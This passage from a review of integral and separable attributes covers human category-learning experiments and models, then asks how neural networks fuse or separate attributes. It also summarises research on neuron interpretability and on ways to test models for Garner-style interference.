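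Soto and colleagues compared the accounts with a task in which one category contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any region with sides parallel to the axes that covers both members of one category also covers both members of the other. A thin diagonal region can cover one category and miss the other, so the direction hypothesis predicts that integral attributes make the task easier. People learned the task faster with integral attributes, as predicted.

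Their other experiment adapted a standard test of whether people add up the effects of two causes, replacing the causes with values on two attributes. With separable attributes, people predicted a larger effect for a stimulus that combined both values than for stimuli with only one of them. With integral attributes, they predicted a smaller effect for the combined stimulus. The direction hypothesis also predicts this pattern, but Shepard's account does not. A thin diagonal region can cover both single-value stimuli and miss the combined one, whereas thin regions parallel to the axes can each cover a single-value stimulus and the combined one.

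Another explanation for the faster learning is that the two members of each category are closer together under Euclidean distance than under city-block distance, even if their differences on each attribute stay the same. This alone gives integral attributes an advantage. Sanborn and colleagues built a model that reproduces the result with round regions and no tilted ones.

People can also use diagonal patterns when attributes are separable. Davidenko and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Concept Generalization in Separable and Integral Stimulus Spaces*, showed 14 people sets of five examples that varied in even steps. In some sets only one attribute varied, and in others both varied together, forming a diagonal pattern. They then rated whether eight new items belonged to the same set. With circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, people extended the pattern more readily when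 only one attribute varied, as Shepard's rectangles predict. But they also extended the diagonal pattern to some degree, which rectangles parallel to the axes cannot explain. Apparently, several examples can reveal a relation between attributes that people would not assume from one example.

### Ignoring an attribute

Nosofsky's generalized context model extends Shepard's law to categories with many examples. It assumes that people remember the examples and compare each new object with all of them. The similarity between objects *x* and *y* is

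*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)), where *d*(*x*, *y*) = ( Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|^*r* )^(1/*r*)

Here *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and *wᵢ* is the attention a person gives to attribute *i*. The weights add up to 1. The probability of putting *x* in category A is *x*'s total similarity to the examples of A, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

The weights can affect generalization much more than the choice of distance does. Suppose *c* is 2 and *r* is 1, and a new mushroom matches a poisonous one in colour but differs in size by 3. With equal weights, their similarity is exp(−3), or about 5%. If the person has learned that only colour matters and gives size no weight, the similarity is 100%, whatever the new mushroom's size. A concept can therefore extend indefinitely along an attribute that a person can ignore. If the attributes are integral,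 the person cannot shift the weights so freely, so an irrelevant difference still lowers the similarity.

This explains a well-known result in category learning. Psychologists call a pair of categories a filtration problem if one attribute is enough to tell them apart, and a condensation problem if people have to combine two. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe, people found the filtration categories easier to learn, even though the condensation categories were further apart and should have been easier based on overall similarity. People could give more weight to the relevant attribute, which in effect stretched the space along that axis and moved the filtration categories further apart. This helps much less with condensation categories, because the boundary between them is diagonal. With integral attributes, people find the condensation categories easier.

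Morphed pictures give a similar result. Blunden and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of cars in which two morphs served as the attributes. People found it no easier to learn a boundary at right angles to one morph than a diagonal one.

### The six category types

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied categories of objects that varied on three attributes, each with two possible values, such as large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. The eight possible objects can be divided into two categories of four in 70 ways, which fall into six structural types. In Type I, category A could contain all the squares. In Type II, it could contain the black squares and the white triangles, whatever their size. In Type IV, it could contain the small black square and the three objects that differ from it on only one attribute.

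Type II has a rule that ignores one of the three attributes, while Type IV requires all three. People in the original study learned Type II faster, even though Type IV's members resemble one another more, which should make it easier to learn by overall similarity.

Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, repeated the study with integral attributes. They taught the problems to 288 students, 48 for each type, using patches that were purple or purple-blue, light or dark, and vivid or greyish. Students continued until they completed four consecutive sets of eight trials without an error or reached 400 trials. The table ranks the problems from easiest to hardest.

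| Type | What decides the category | Shape, colour and size | Hue, brightness and saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One attribute | 1st | 1st |
| II | A combination of two attributes | 2nd | 5th |
| III | One attribute, with exceptions | 3rd to 5th | 3rd |
| IV | Resemblance to a central member | 3rd to 5th | 2nd |
| V | One attribute, with exceptions | 3rd to 5th | 4th |
| VI | All three attributes, object by object | 6th | 6th |

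Students made reliably more errors on Type II than on Types III and IV, but not reliably more than on Type V. Type II was harder than Type IV no matter which attribute was irrelevant.

The generalized context model shows how attention can produce this change. Suppose a learner has seen all eight objects and divides attention equally among the three attributes, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. With city-block distance, the model classifies 64% of objects correctly in Type II and 72% in Type IV. If the learner ignores the irrelevant attribute in Type II and divides its attention between the other two, accuracy rises to 76%. Ignoring an attribute in Type IV lowers accuracy to 68%. With Euclidean distance and equal attention, as for integral attributes, accuracy is 62% in Type II and 67% in Type IV.

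Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted a related model called ALCOVE, which gradually learns how to distribute attention. It matched the order of difficulty of all six colour problems, and the best fit had an attention-learning rate of zero, meaning the model did not learn to redistribute attention. They caution that their students learned every problem more slowly than people in the earlier studies, so the colours may have been harder to tell apart. But slower learning alone would not obviously make Type II harder to learn than Type IV.

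Type II also helps explain why the task with two pairs of opposite corners was easier with integral attributes. The two problems have the same rule, but Type II adds a third, irrelevant attribute. Separability helps people ignore that attribute, but it doesn't have this benefit in the opposite-corners task, where there is no irrelevant attribute.

Separability does not always produce an advantage for Type II. Sanborn and colleagues review experiments with shape, size and colour in which the advantage appeared only when the irrelevant attribute was shape, and others in which it appeared only when that attribute was size. Another experiment used the colour of a border and the presence of dots or a diagonal line inside it. People learned quickly when one attribute decided the category, so they could attend to attributes singly, but they found Type II no easier than Type IV. People who can ignore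 two attributes and use the third may still find it hard to ignore one and combine the other two.

### How people come to separate attributes

Young children rely more than adults on overall similarity. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted six objects into whatever groups they liked. The objects varied on two attributes. Three- and four-year-olds mostly grouped objects that were similar overall. Five-year-olds were almost as likely to group objects that were close on one attribute as objects that were similar overall, and adults overwhelmingly grouped objects that matched exactly on one attribute.

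Children's ability to ignore attributes develops in stages. In a study of the six category types, three-year-olds struggled with Type I but did as well as adults on Type IV, so they probably hadn't just misunderstood the task. Five- and eight-year-olds matched adults on Type I but did worse on Type II.

Earlier sorting studies were more ambiguous, because a child who attended to just one attribute could produce groups that looked like they were based on overall similarity. Conversely, *Exploring And Reexploring Issues Of Integrality, Perceptual Sensitivity, And Dimensional Salience* argues that children who perceive only whole objects and their overall similarity can seem to group them by one attribute.

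The evidence about colour experts suggests that adults can learn to separate attributes too. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues discuss, adults practised sorting 16 colours by saturation, by brightness or by both, and saw each colour 20 times. They got better at telling neighbouring colours apart, especially on the attribute they had sorted by. But those who practised with only one attribute also improved on the other. If training had only shifted attention to the practised attribute, they should have got worse at the other one.

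Learning a category can change how similar things look. In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) taught people to sort unfamiliar black-and-white textures into two categories. Those who succeeded then judged textures from different categories to be less alike than before, while those who failed showed no reliable change. The study did not test whether people had separated the underlying attributes, and better discrimination does not in itself show that they had learned to ignore any of them.

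Garner's sorting task is a more direct test. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment with morphed faces in which untrained people lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy when an irrelevant morph varied. People who had first learned to categorize faces by the relevant morph lost only 0.2 points, and their response times also showed less interference. The test paired the relevant morph with a new one, so participants could not rely on remembering the training faces.

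Results from other training studies conflict. Blunden and colleagues describe one in which people learned a boundary between morphed faces and then switched to another. People did better when the new boundary was at right angles to the old one than when it was at 45 degrees, which suggests that they had come to treat the morphs as natural axes. A second team found no such effect with rounded blobs. A third found it with blobs after starting people on the easiest cases and moving gradually towards the boundary. Since some of Blunden's participants processed face morphs separately to begin with, training may sometimes reveal an ability that people already have.

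### Learning the axes from natural categories

Most models of categorization, including Nosofsky's, take the separable attributes as given. Sanborn and colleagues built REFRESH to explain where these attributes come from. The model represents each category as one or more clusters of points, which can be round or elongated in any direction. As REFRESH learns many categories, it also learns which cluster shapes are common and predicts that new clusters will have similar shapes.

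Before training, REFRESH had a bias toward round clusters and generalized equally in every direction. The researchers then trained it on six artificial clusters, three of them ten times as wide as they were tall and three ten times as tall as they were wide. A new example could belong to either kind of cluster, so REFRESH averaged over both and generalized furthest along the horizontal and vertical axes. This pattern resembled city-block distance. When the researchers rotated all the training clusters by 45 degrees, the preferred axes rotated with them, so the axes came from the categories rather than from the coordinates used to describe the objects.

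To see whether natural categories have suitable shapes, Sanborn and colleagues analysed 7,955 photographs of objects in 107 categories that young children learn to name. They measured each object's lightness, hue and saturation, along with seven mathematical properties of its outline. Categories with a wide spread on one attribute of colour tended to have a wide spread on the others, but spread in colour was almost unrelated to spread in shape, as Shepard had proposed. The result also helps to answer Hyman and Well's charge of circularity, because the measurements didn't depend on anyone's judgement of how similar the objects looked.

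After training on two colour attributes and two shape attributes, REFRESH generalized with an exponent near 2 for the colour pair and near 1 for each pairing of colour with shape. The exponent was also near 2 for the shape pair, although people can separate some shape attributes, such as aspect ratio and curvature. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that the mathematical properties they measured may not be the ones people use. They left out size because photographers tend to frame objects at a standard size, so photographs don't show how an object looks larger as a person approaches it. The photographs therefore provide no direct evidence on size and colour, the textbook example of a separable pair.

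REFRESH also reproduces the difference between filtration and condensation, the reversal of Types II and IV, and the main changes in how children sort objects. These results are weaker evidence about the effects of experience than the work with photographs. Training the model was too slow for most of the simulations, so the researchers chose the cluster shapes it expects by hand to match human behaviour. To make Type II easier than Type IV, they had to include clusters that were narrow on two attributes at once, and they found no evidence of such clusters in the photographs. The simulations show that these expectations would produce the human pattern, but not whether people learn them from everyday categories.

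REFRESH does not fit some of the human results. It predicts that adults should learn Type IV faster than children, but the study of children found no such difference. Colour training improves its performance less than it improved people's. REFRESH also benefits most from training on both attributes, whereas people seemed to benefit at least as much from training on one. It barely reproduces people's extra sensitivity to differences that cross a category boundary. Because it does not account for response times, it can explain Garner interference only as a loss of accuracy.

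The model also does not show that people must learn their separable attributes. Sanborn and colleagues accept that evolution could have supplied some of them, such as size and colour, which might simply emerge as children grow. That is much less plausible for attributes made from arbitrary mixtures of faces.

REFRESH's largest gap is that it cannot reproduce how people extend names to different kinds of thing. Adults who learn a name for a solid object with a complex shape usually apply it to other objects of that shape, even if the material is different. They are much less likely to go by shape if the example is a blob of some substance. REFRESH misses this difference because it applies the same assumptions about cluster shape everywhere in the space. Sanborn and colleagues propose letting those assumptions vary across the space, so that the model could learn to ignore material when naming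 bowls and shape when naming kinds of paste.

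## What makes a neural network fuse or separate attributes?

An ordinary neural network starts out with no preferred axes among its inputs. Suppose it receives the size and brightness of an object as two numbers and has to learn which objects belong to a category. It learns a boundary that depends on an equal mixture of size and brightness as easily as one that depends on size alone. In this respect it treats any two attributes much as people treat integral ones. If a network comes to favour some axes over others, something else must have caused the preference, such as the way its inputs are encoded, its task, or limits on its activity.

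### Rotating the inputs

The first layer of a network multiplies the input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Rotating the inputs turns each *x* into *Rx*. A second network with first-layer weights *WR*ᵀ would undo the rotation, because *WR*ᵀ*Rx* = *Wx*. If its later layers match the first network's, it gives the same output for *Rx* as the first network gives for *x*.

Training preserves this match. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a single example, it changes *W* by −*ηδx*ᵀ, where *η* is the step size and *δ* lists the error signals that reach the first layer. It changes the second network's weights by −*ηδ*(*Rx*)ᵀ = −*ηδx*ᵀ*R*ᵀ. The second network's new weights are therefore (*W* − *ηδx*ᵀ)*R*ᵀ, the first network's new weights, rotated, so the two networks make the same errors at every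 step.

Developers usually start training from random weights. If they draw each weight independently from the same bell curve, *W* and *WR*ᵀ are equally likely starting points, so on average the network learns the rotated problem as fast as the original. A rotation of 45 degrees turns a filtration problem, which depends on one attribute, into a condensation problem, which depends on both.

Euclidean distance has the same symmetry, since rotating the axes changes city-block distances but not straight-line ones. Tijsseling and Gluck (2002), in *A connectionist approach to processing dimensional interaction*, note that this is why rotation does not affect the space that describes integral attributes but disrupts the space for separable ones. The resemblance to human perception is only partial, since people still find saturation and brightness easier to use than arbitrary mixtures of the two.

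Many real networks lack this symmetry. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. More importantly, a network that processes pictures receives them as pixels, and rotating pixel space does not simply replace size with a mixture of size and brightness. The argument therefore applies directly only when the inputs are the attributes themselves.

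### Adding attention

In the early 1990s, psychologists modeled human category learning with small neural networks. They trained these networks by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the layers to calculate the changes gradient descent requires. Kruschke (1993), in *Human Category Learning*, compared such a network with new data from people and found that the network failed to attend selectively to attributes as people do.

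The comparison used rectangles that varied in height, each with a vertical line inside that varied in position. Two groups of people learned categories that depended on one of these attributes, and two other groups learned categories that depended on both, which is called a condensation problem. People did better when one attribute was enough. Tijsseling and Gluck explain that a standard backpropagation network doesn't find one-attribute categories easier, because it can place a boundary between categories at any angle. It may even learn the condensation problem faster, since differences on both attributes help to separate the categories.

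Kruschke's remedy was to build attention into the network. The resulting model, *ALCOVE*, which Nosofsky and Palmeri later fitted to their colour problems, gives each attribute its own input unit with an adjustable attention strength. Like the attention weights in the generalized context model, these strengths stretch or shrink the space only along the input axes, so they help much more with filtration than with condensation. Rotating the inputs therefore changes how fast the model learns.

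Whoever builds an ALCOVE model has to choose its axes, so ALCOVE does not explain where they come from. Tijsseling and Gluck tried to avoid this by giving their network images, which they first passed through Gabor filters. These filters respond to edges at particular angles and resemble cells in the early visual cortex. A plain backpropagation network given the filter responses still showed no advantage for filtration. When they gave every input and hidden unit an attention strength, the network learned filtration problems more easily and learned all the problems about twice as fast.

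### What the task requires

The filter responses already captured most of the difference between integral and separable pairs. Tijsseling and Gluck also ran a version of Garner's sorting task, counting passes through the training data instead of measuring response times. The location and tilt of a line are an integral pair for people, and varying either one slowed the network's learning of the other. With the rectangles, varying the height slowed learning of the line's position, but varying the position did not slow learning of the height.

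This interference appeared only in networks that had to identify each stimulus as well as sort it. Identification requires a network to preserve every difference between the stimuli. A network that only had to sort could discard the irrelevant differences, and it soon relied on the relevant attribute, even for pairs that people find integral. Tijsseling and Gluck suggest that people may covertly identify objects while sorting them, which would explain why they show interference even when asked only to sort.

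So a plain network can learn to ignore an attribute, but it learns to ignore size no more easily than some mixture of size and brightness. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) trained networks on lists of binary features, only some of which went with the category. Training gave more weight to the features that did and less to the rest, which generally moved the two categories further apart inside the network. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows mathematically that efficient category learning expands a network's representation near the boundaries between categories. In both accounts, the categories determine which directions the network stretches, so people and a network that learn different categories may end up with different axes.

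### When attributes get their own neurons

Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Many artificial networks, whose units are also called neurons, have similar constraints. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero, and developers often penalize large weights. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such constraints lead a network to give each attribute its own neurons.

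Dorrell and colleagues' basic model encodes attributes in the activity of its neurons and reconstructs them from that activity. Both steps are linear apart from added constants, and no neuron's activity can be negative. They look for the network that reconstructs the attributes perfectly with the lowest sum of average squared activity and a penalty on the weights.

Let *x* be an object's size and *y* its brightness, each measured from its average. A neuron for size alone has the activity *x* + *c*. The constant *c*, called the bias, must be large enough to keep the activity from going negative, and any excess wastes energy. If the smallest object has *x* = −1, the best bias is 1. A mixed neuron with the activity *x* + *y* + *c* needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest value of *x* + *y* in the data. If the darkest object has *y* = −1 and is also the smallest, that value is −2, so the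 bias has to be 2. Energy depends on the square of the activity, so this bias adds 4 to the energy, while the biases of two separate neurons add 2 in total. If no object is both very small and very dark, the mixed neuron can have a smaller bias and may use less energy than two separate neurons.

Correlation also affects the cost, because a neuron that adds two correlated attributes reaches more extreme values. For two attributes, the cheapest network uses only separate neurons if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights *a* and *b*,

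(min[*ax* + *by*])² + 2*ab*⟨*xy*⟩ > (*a* min *x*)² + (*b* min *y*)²

Each minimum is over all the objects in the data, and ⟨*xy*⟩ is the average product of the two attributes. The formula assumes that each attribute's lowest value is no further from the average than its highest, which may require reversing an axis. The left side is the penalty for the mixed neuron's bias plus the effect of correlation, and the right side is the penalty for the separate biases.

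Suppose first that the data contain all four combinations of small or large with dark or bright, with each attribute scored as −1 or 1. Small dark objects and large bright ones each make up 40% of the data, and the other two kinds 10% each, so the correlation is 0.6. Because every combination occurs, the lowest value of *ax* + *by* is −(|*a*| + |*b*|). The left side exceeds the right by 2|*ab*| + 1.2*ab*, which is positive whatever the signs of *a* and *b*. The attributes therefore get separate neurons, as they would at any correlation that isn't perfect.

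Now suppose that every object with an extreme value on one attribute is average on the other. The four equally common kinds are (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the attributes are uncorrelated. With *a* = *b* = 1, the lowest sum is −1. The left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 2, so the condition fails and the most efficient network mixes the attributes.

The table compares the total energy of two separate neurons, *x* and *y*, with that of two mixed neurons, (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2, each with its bias added. Both pairs carry the same information and have equally large weights.

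| Data | Correlation | Separate pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Extreme on one attribute, average on the other | 0 | 3 | 2 |

On a graph, the first set of objects marks the corners of a square and the second the corners of a diamond. The best representation depends mostly on whether the data reach the corners of the range, even if few examples do. When Dorrell and colleagues removed a single critical point from one data set, the best representation changed from separate to mixed neurons.

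In one test of more complex networks, the network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output both the region containing the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. When the two answers were unrelated, networks with non-negative activity and energy penalties used separate neurons for them, but networks without these constraints did not. Leaving out the corner combinations made neurons mix the two answers much more. Correlating the answers so that they were just as informative about each other, while keeping the corners, had a smaller effect.

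The theory suggests another reason why a network might mix brightness and saturation. Very dark and very pale colours cannot be vivid, so some extreme values of the two attributes never occur together. Shepard instead explains why people fuse them by how widely each kind of thing varies on both attributes.

### Too few dimensions

Dorrell and colleagues assume that a network has more neurons than attributes. A network with fewer neurons has to drop or compress some information, and merging correlated attributes loses the least. Suppose honesty and politeness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a linear network can store only one number. It does best by storing their sum, which lets it reconstruct 90% of the total variation. If it stored honesty alone and estimated politeness from it, it could reconstruct only 82%.

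Merging discards the difference between the attributes. If a reply is one unit above average on honesty and one unit below average on politeness, the sum is zero, so the network reconstructs the reply as average on both. The loss is small over the training data because such replies are rare, but it affects exactly the replies whose honesty and politeness differ.

Superposition is another way to save space when attributes rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the idea prominent in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. The small networks they trained could also merge correlated features into one shared direction when space was short. Prieto and colleagues later found that limited space had a similar effect on correlated attributes.

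Merging loses the distinction between related attributes, unlike superposition, which keeps unrelated attributes recoverable because they seldom interfere. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes what looks like merging in versions of an image model that varied in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

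### Attributes that need two dimensions

Some attributes do not fit on a single axis, however much room a network has. Language models can place the days of the week in a ring. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a model needs both coordinates to represent the day. The two coordinates are also not independent attributes, because knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second.

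Engels and colleagues found such rings in language models. They call a feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that do not occur together. If size and brightness varied independently, they would be reducible even if a network stored them as mixtures, because a rotation could recover the original axes. A ring can't be split this way, because it is still a ring after any rotation. Hue also forms a circle in most colour systems, so a model might need two numbers to represent what people regard as one attribute. But irreducibility describes how a model's activity varies and integrality describes behaviour, so brightness and saturation can be integral for people even if an experimenter varies them independently.

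A single direction may also have more than one use. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. One vector produced four different behaviours, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. These results show that changing a model's activity along a direction can do more than strengthen or weaken one attribute. But he trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results don't show that models normally store attributes this way.

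### Do single neurons carry single meanings?

Attributes would be much easier to find in a network if each had its own neuron. As Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recall in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, early studies found neurons that closely matched recognizable concepts. But one neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons polysemantic when they seem to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata recalls that when researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another image model, the directions in which activity varied most gave more complete and understandable explanations than the neurons did.

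A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though many researchers attributed polysemantic neurons to it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network may store attributes along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. The mixed pair in the table above is an example. To find attributes that neurons seemed to mix, researchers trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

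In 2026 several groups argued that neurons were more informative than this history suggested. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each piece of text, called the residual stream. Blocks called MLPs read this vector and add to it, and their hidden units are the neurons discussed here. One reason to expect meaningful axes at these units is that each applies its activation function separately, so rotating the layer would change what it computes. The residual stream has no such function for each coordinate. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects compression through overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference.

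Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to its design and to weak tools. With a changed design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

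Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In many apparent mixtures, one function seems to have grown out of another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He cautions that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

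In a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues measured a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one causal role or one that greatly outweighed the rest, and short descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage rather than in random text. Tigges and colleagues still conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

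*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written at Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these contributions with the J-lens, a method that estimates which concepts a model's internal activity represents. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the J-lens's estimates, and proposes a corrected version.

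The 90% and 1% figures therefore measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for a neuron having a single meaning, including firing on similar inputs and having one causal role, and notes that a neuron can meet one criterion but not another. The "John" neuron seems to have one causal role but fire on dissimilar inputs.

Other researchers doubt how much the new findings explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its prediction error within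 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction may therefore require a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

### One meaning per neuron is not enough

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the model might not separate the attributes that people separate. For example, a layer could have four neurons, one each for objects that are large and bright, large and dark, small and bright, and small and dark. None would represent size separately from brightness. A later layer could recover size by combining the two "large" neurons, but whether it does depends on what training required. Conversely, each neuron in the mixed pair above responds to both size and brightness, yet adding their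 outputs gives the size exactly.

A neuron with a single meaning can also combine things that people would separate. According to Cammarata's newer interpretation, the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. A neuron might likewise represent a general pleasantness that polite and honest replies have in common. "Pleasant reply" would be a reasonable label, but the neuron would not distinguish honesty from charm. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* found a related problem with neurons that seem to specialize in one kind of fact. Many were used for several kinds, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the categories in researchers' tests did not match how the model organizes facts.

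Labels also depend on the text researchers use to find them. If every polite passage in a collection is also honest, "polite" and "polite and honest" describe a neuron's activity equally well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers study a model's internals partly to predict how it will behave in situations unlike its training data. In those situations, the two labels would lead to different predictions.

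In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text. These neurons detected harm better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have done better partly because the labels gave them extra information, and partly because the attribute people call harm may be spread across many neurons, each of which represents something narrower or slightly different.

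## How can a model be tested for fused attributes?

Garner's task relies on response times, because people rarely make enough errors on such easy judgements to show interference. A standard neural network performs the same sequence of calculations whether an image is easy or hard to classify, so its response times don't show interference. Researchers have to use another measure to test whether it fuses two attributes.

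### Substitutes for reaction time

One substitute is the margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. For a yes-or-no question,

*m* = log P(yes) − log P(no)

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions about pictures with and without an unrelated passage. In one test, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B had to say whether an object was present. The passage lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but the new margins between "yes" and "no" were roughly 0.55 times the old ones, minus 1.05. A "yes" with a margin of 4 would therefore drop to 1.15 and stay a "yes", so accuracy wouldn't reflect the change. A "yes" with a margin of 1.5 would drop less, to about −0.2, but become a "no".

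Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text is another possible stand-in for time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that, after controlling for question length, text length correlated with people's response times in models such as GPT-OSS-120B. But *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cautions that such correlations do not show that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

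A few networks produce response times by design. The network in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) accumulates random spikes that gradually reduce its uncertainty about an image, and it answers when the uncertainty falls below a threshold. Like people, it takes longer when there are more possible answers, and it trades speed against accuracy. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a network whose time per image correlates with human response times, though the correlation is only 0.15 among the 60% of images that people classified fastest. Such models could do Garner's task almost unchanged, but the results might not apply to standard networks.

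Researchers can also compare how many examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy when the irrelevant attribute is fixed and when it varies. Tijsseling and Gluck similarly counted passes through the training data. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) uses a related measure, the number of samples shown divided by performance on new tasks. Learning speed shows how hard the attributes are to separate during training, but a network that learns slowly may still eventually separate them perfectly.

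### Filtering cost

The simplest translation of Garner interference replaces time with accuracy:

Filtering cost = accuracy in baseline − accuracy in filtering

This fails if the network is fixed and receives one image at a time. Such a network has no memory of the other images in a block, so it gives the same answer to a given image in every block. Since the baseline and filtering blocks use the same images, its overall performance is the same in both, however badly it confuses the attributes. If human interference comes from memory of the previous trial, as Fitousi proposes, such a network lacks the mechanism that produces it.

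The test works only if the block affects the answers. One way to ensure this is to train a separate readout for each block, using the same number of examples, and test it on new examples from that block. Suppose size *s* and brightness *b* are each −1 or 1, and the readout receives only *s* + 0.6*b*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Among dark objects, small ones average −1.6 and large ones 0.4, so the best cut-off is −0.6, which classifies 84% correctly by size. Among bright objects, the best cut-off is 0.6, with the same accuracy. When brightness varies, the readout must use one cut-off for both dark and bright objects. The best is 0, which classifies 80% correctly, 4 points lower than when brightness is fixed.

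Researchers can still test a fixed network with the filtering-block method that Soto and colleagues recommend, but they compare accuracy instead of response times. In the example, a cut-off of 0 classifies 95% of large bright objects correctly but only 66% of large dark ones.

### Does a readout still work when the other attribute changes?

Cross-condition generalization tests whether a readout trained at one level of an attribute works at another. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) describes the procedure for brain recordings. The researchers train a linear readout to tell high from low value when items appear on the left, then test it on left-side trials not used in training and on trials with items on the right. If accuracy is much lower for items on the right, the readout depends on position.

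In the example with size and brightness, a readout trained on dark objects has a cut-off of −0.6. With that cut-off, its accuracy drops from 84% on dark objects to 70% on bright ones, because brightness raises every size reading by 1.2. Raising the cut-off by 1.2, to 0.6, restores the accuracy to 84%.

A readout can also fail because the direction itself changes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for this case. Let **u**_red be the difference between a network's average representations of red squares and red circles, and **u**_blue the same difference for blue shapes. Let *α* be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a readout learns shape from red examples, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

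Φ( −*α* ‖**u**_blue‖ / 2*σ* )

where *σ* is the spread of the blue readings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average blue square and the average blue circle are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2% when *α* is 1, 16% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0. The formula assumes that researchers have recentred the cut-off for the blue shapes, so it would not detect the shift in the example above. Testing with and without recentring distinguishes a shift from a change of direction.

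Accuracy below chance is also informative. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), researchers trained a readout on brain activity related to the prey that people chose to chase in a game, then tested it on activity related to the other prey. The readout was right only 26% of the time, whereas activity with no relevant information would have given about 50%. The direction had reversed, so flipping every answer would make the readout right 74% of the time.

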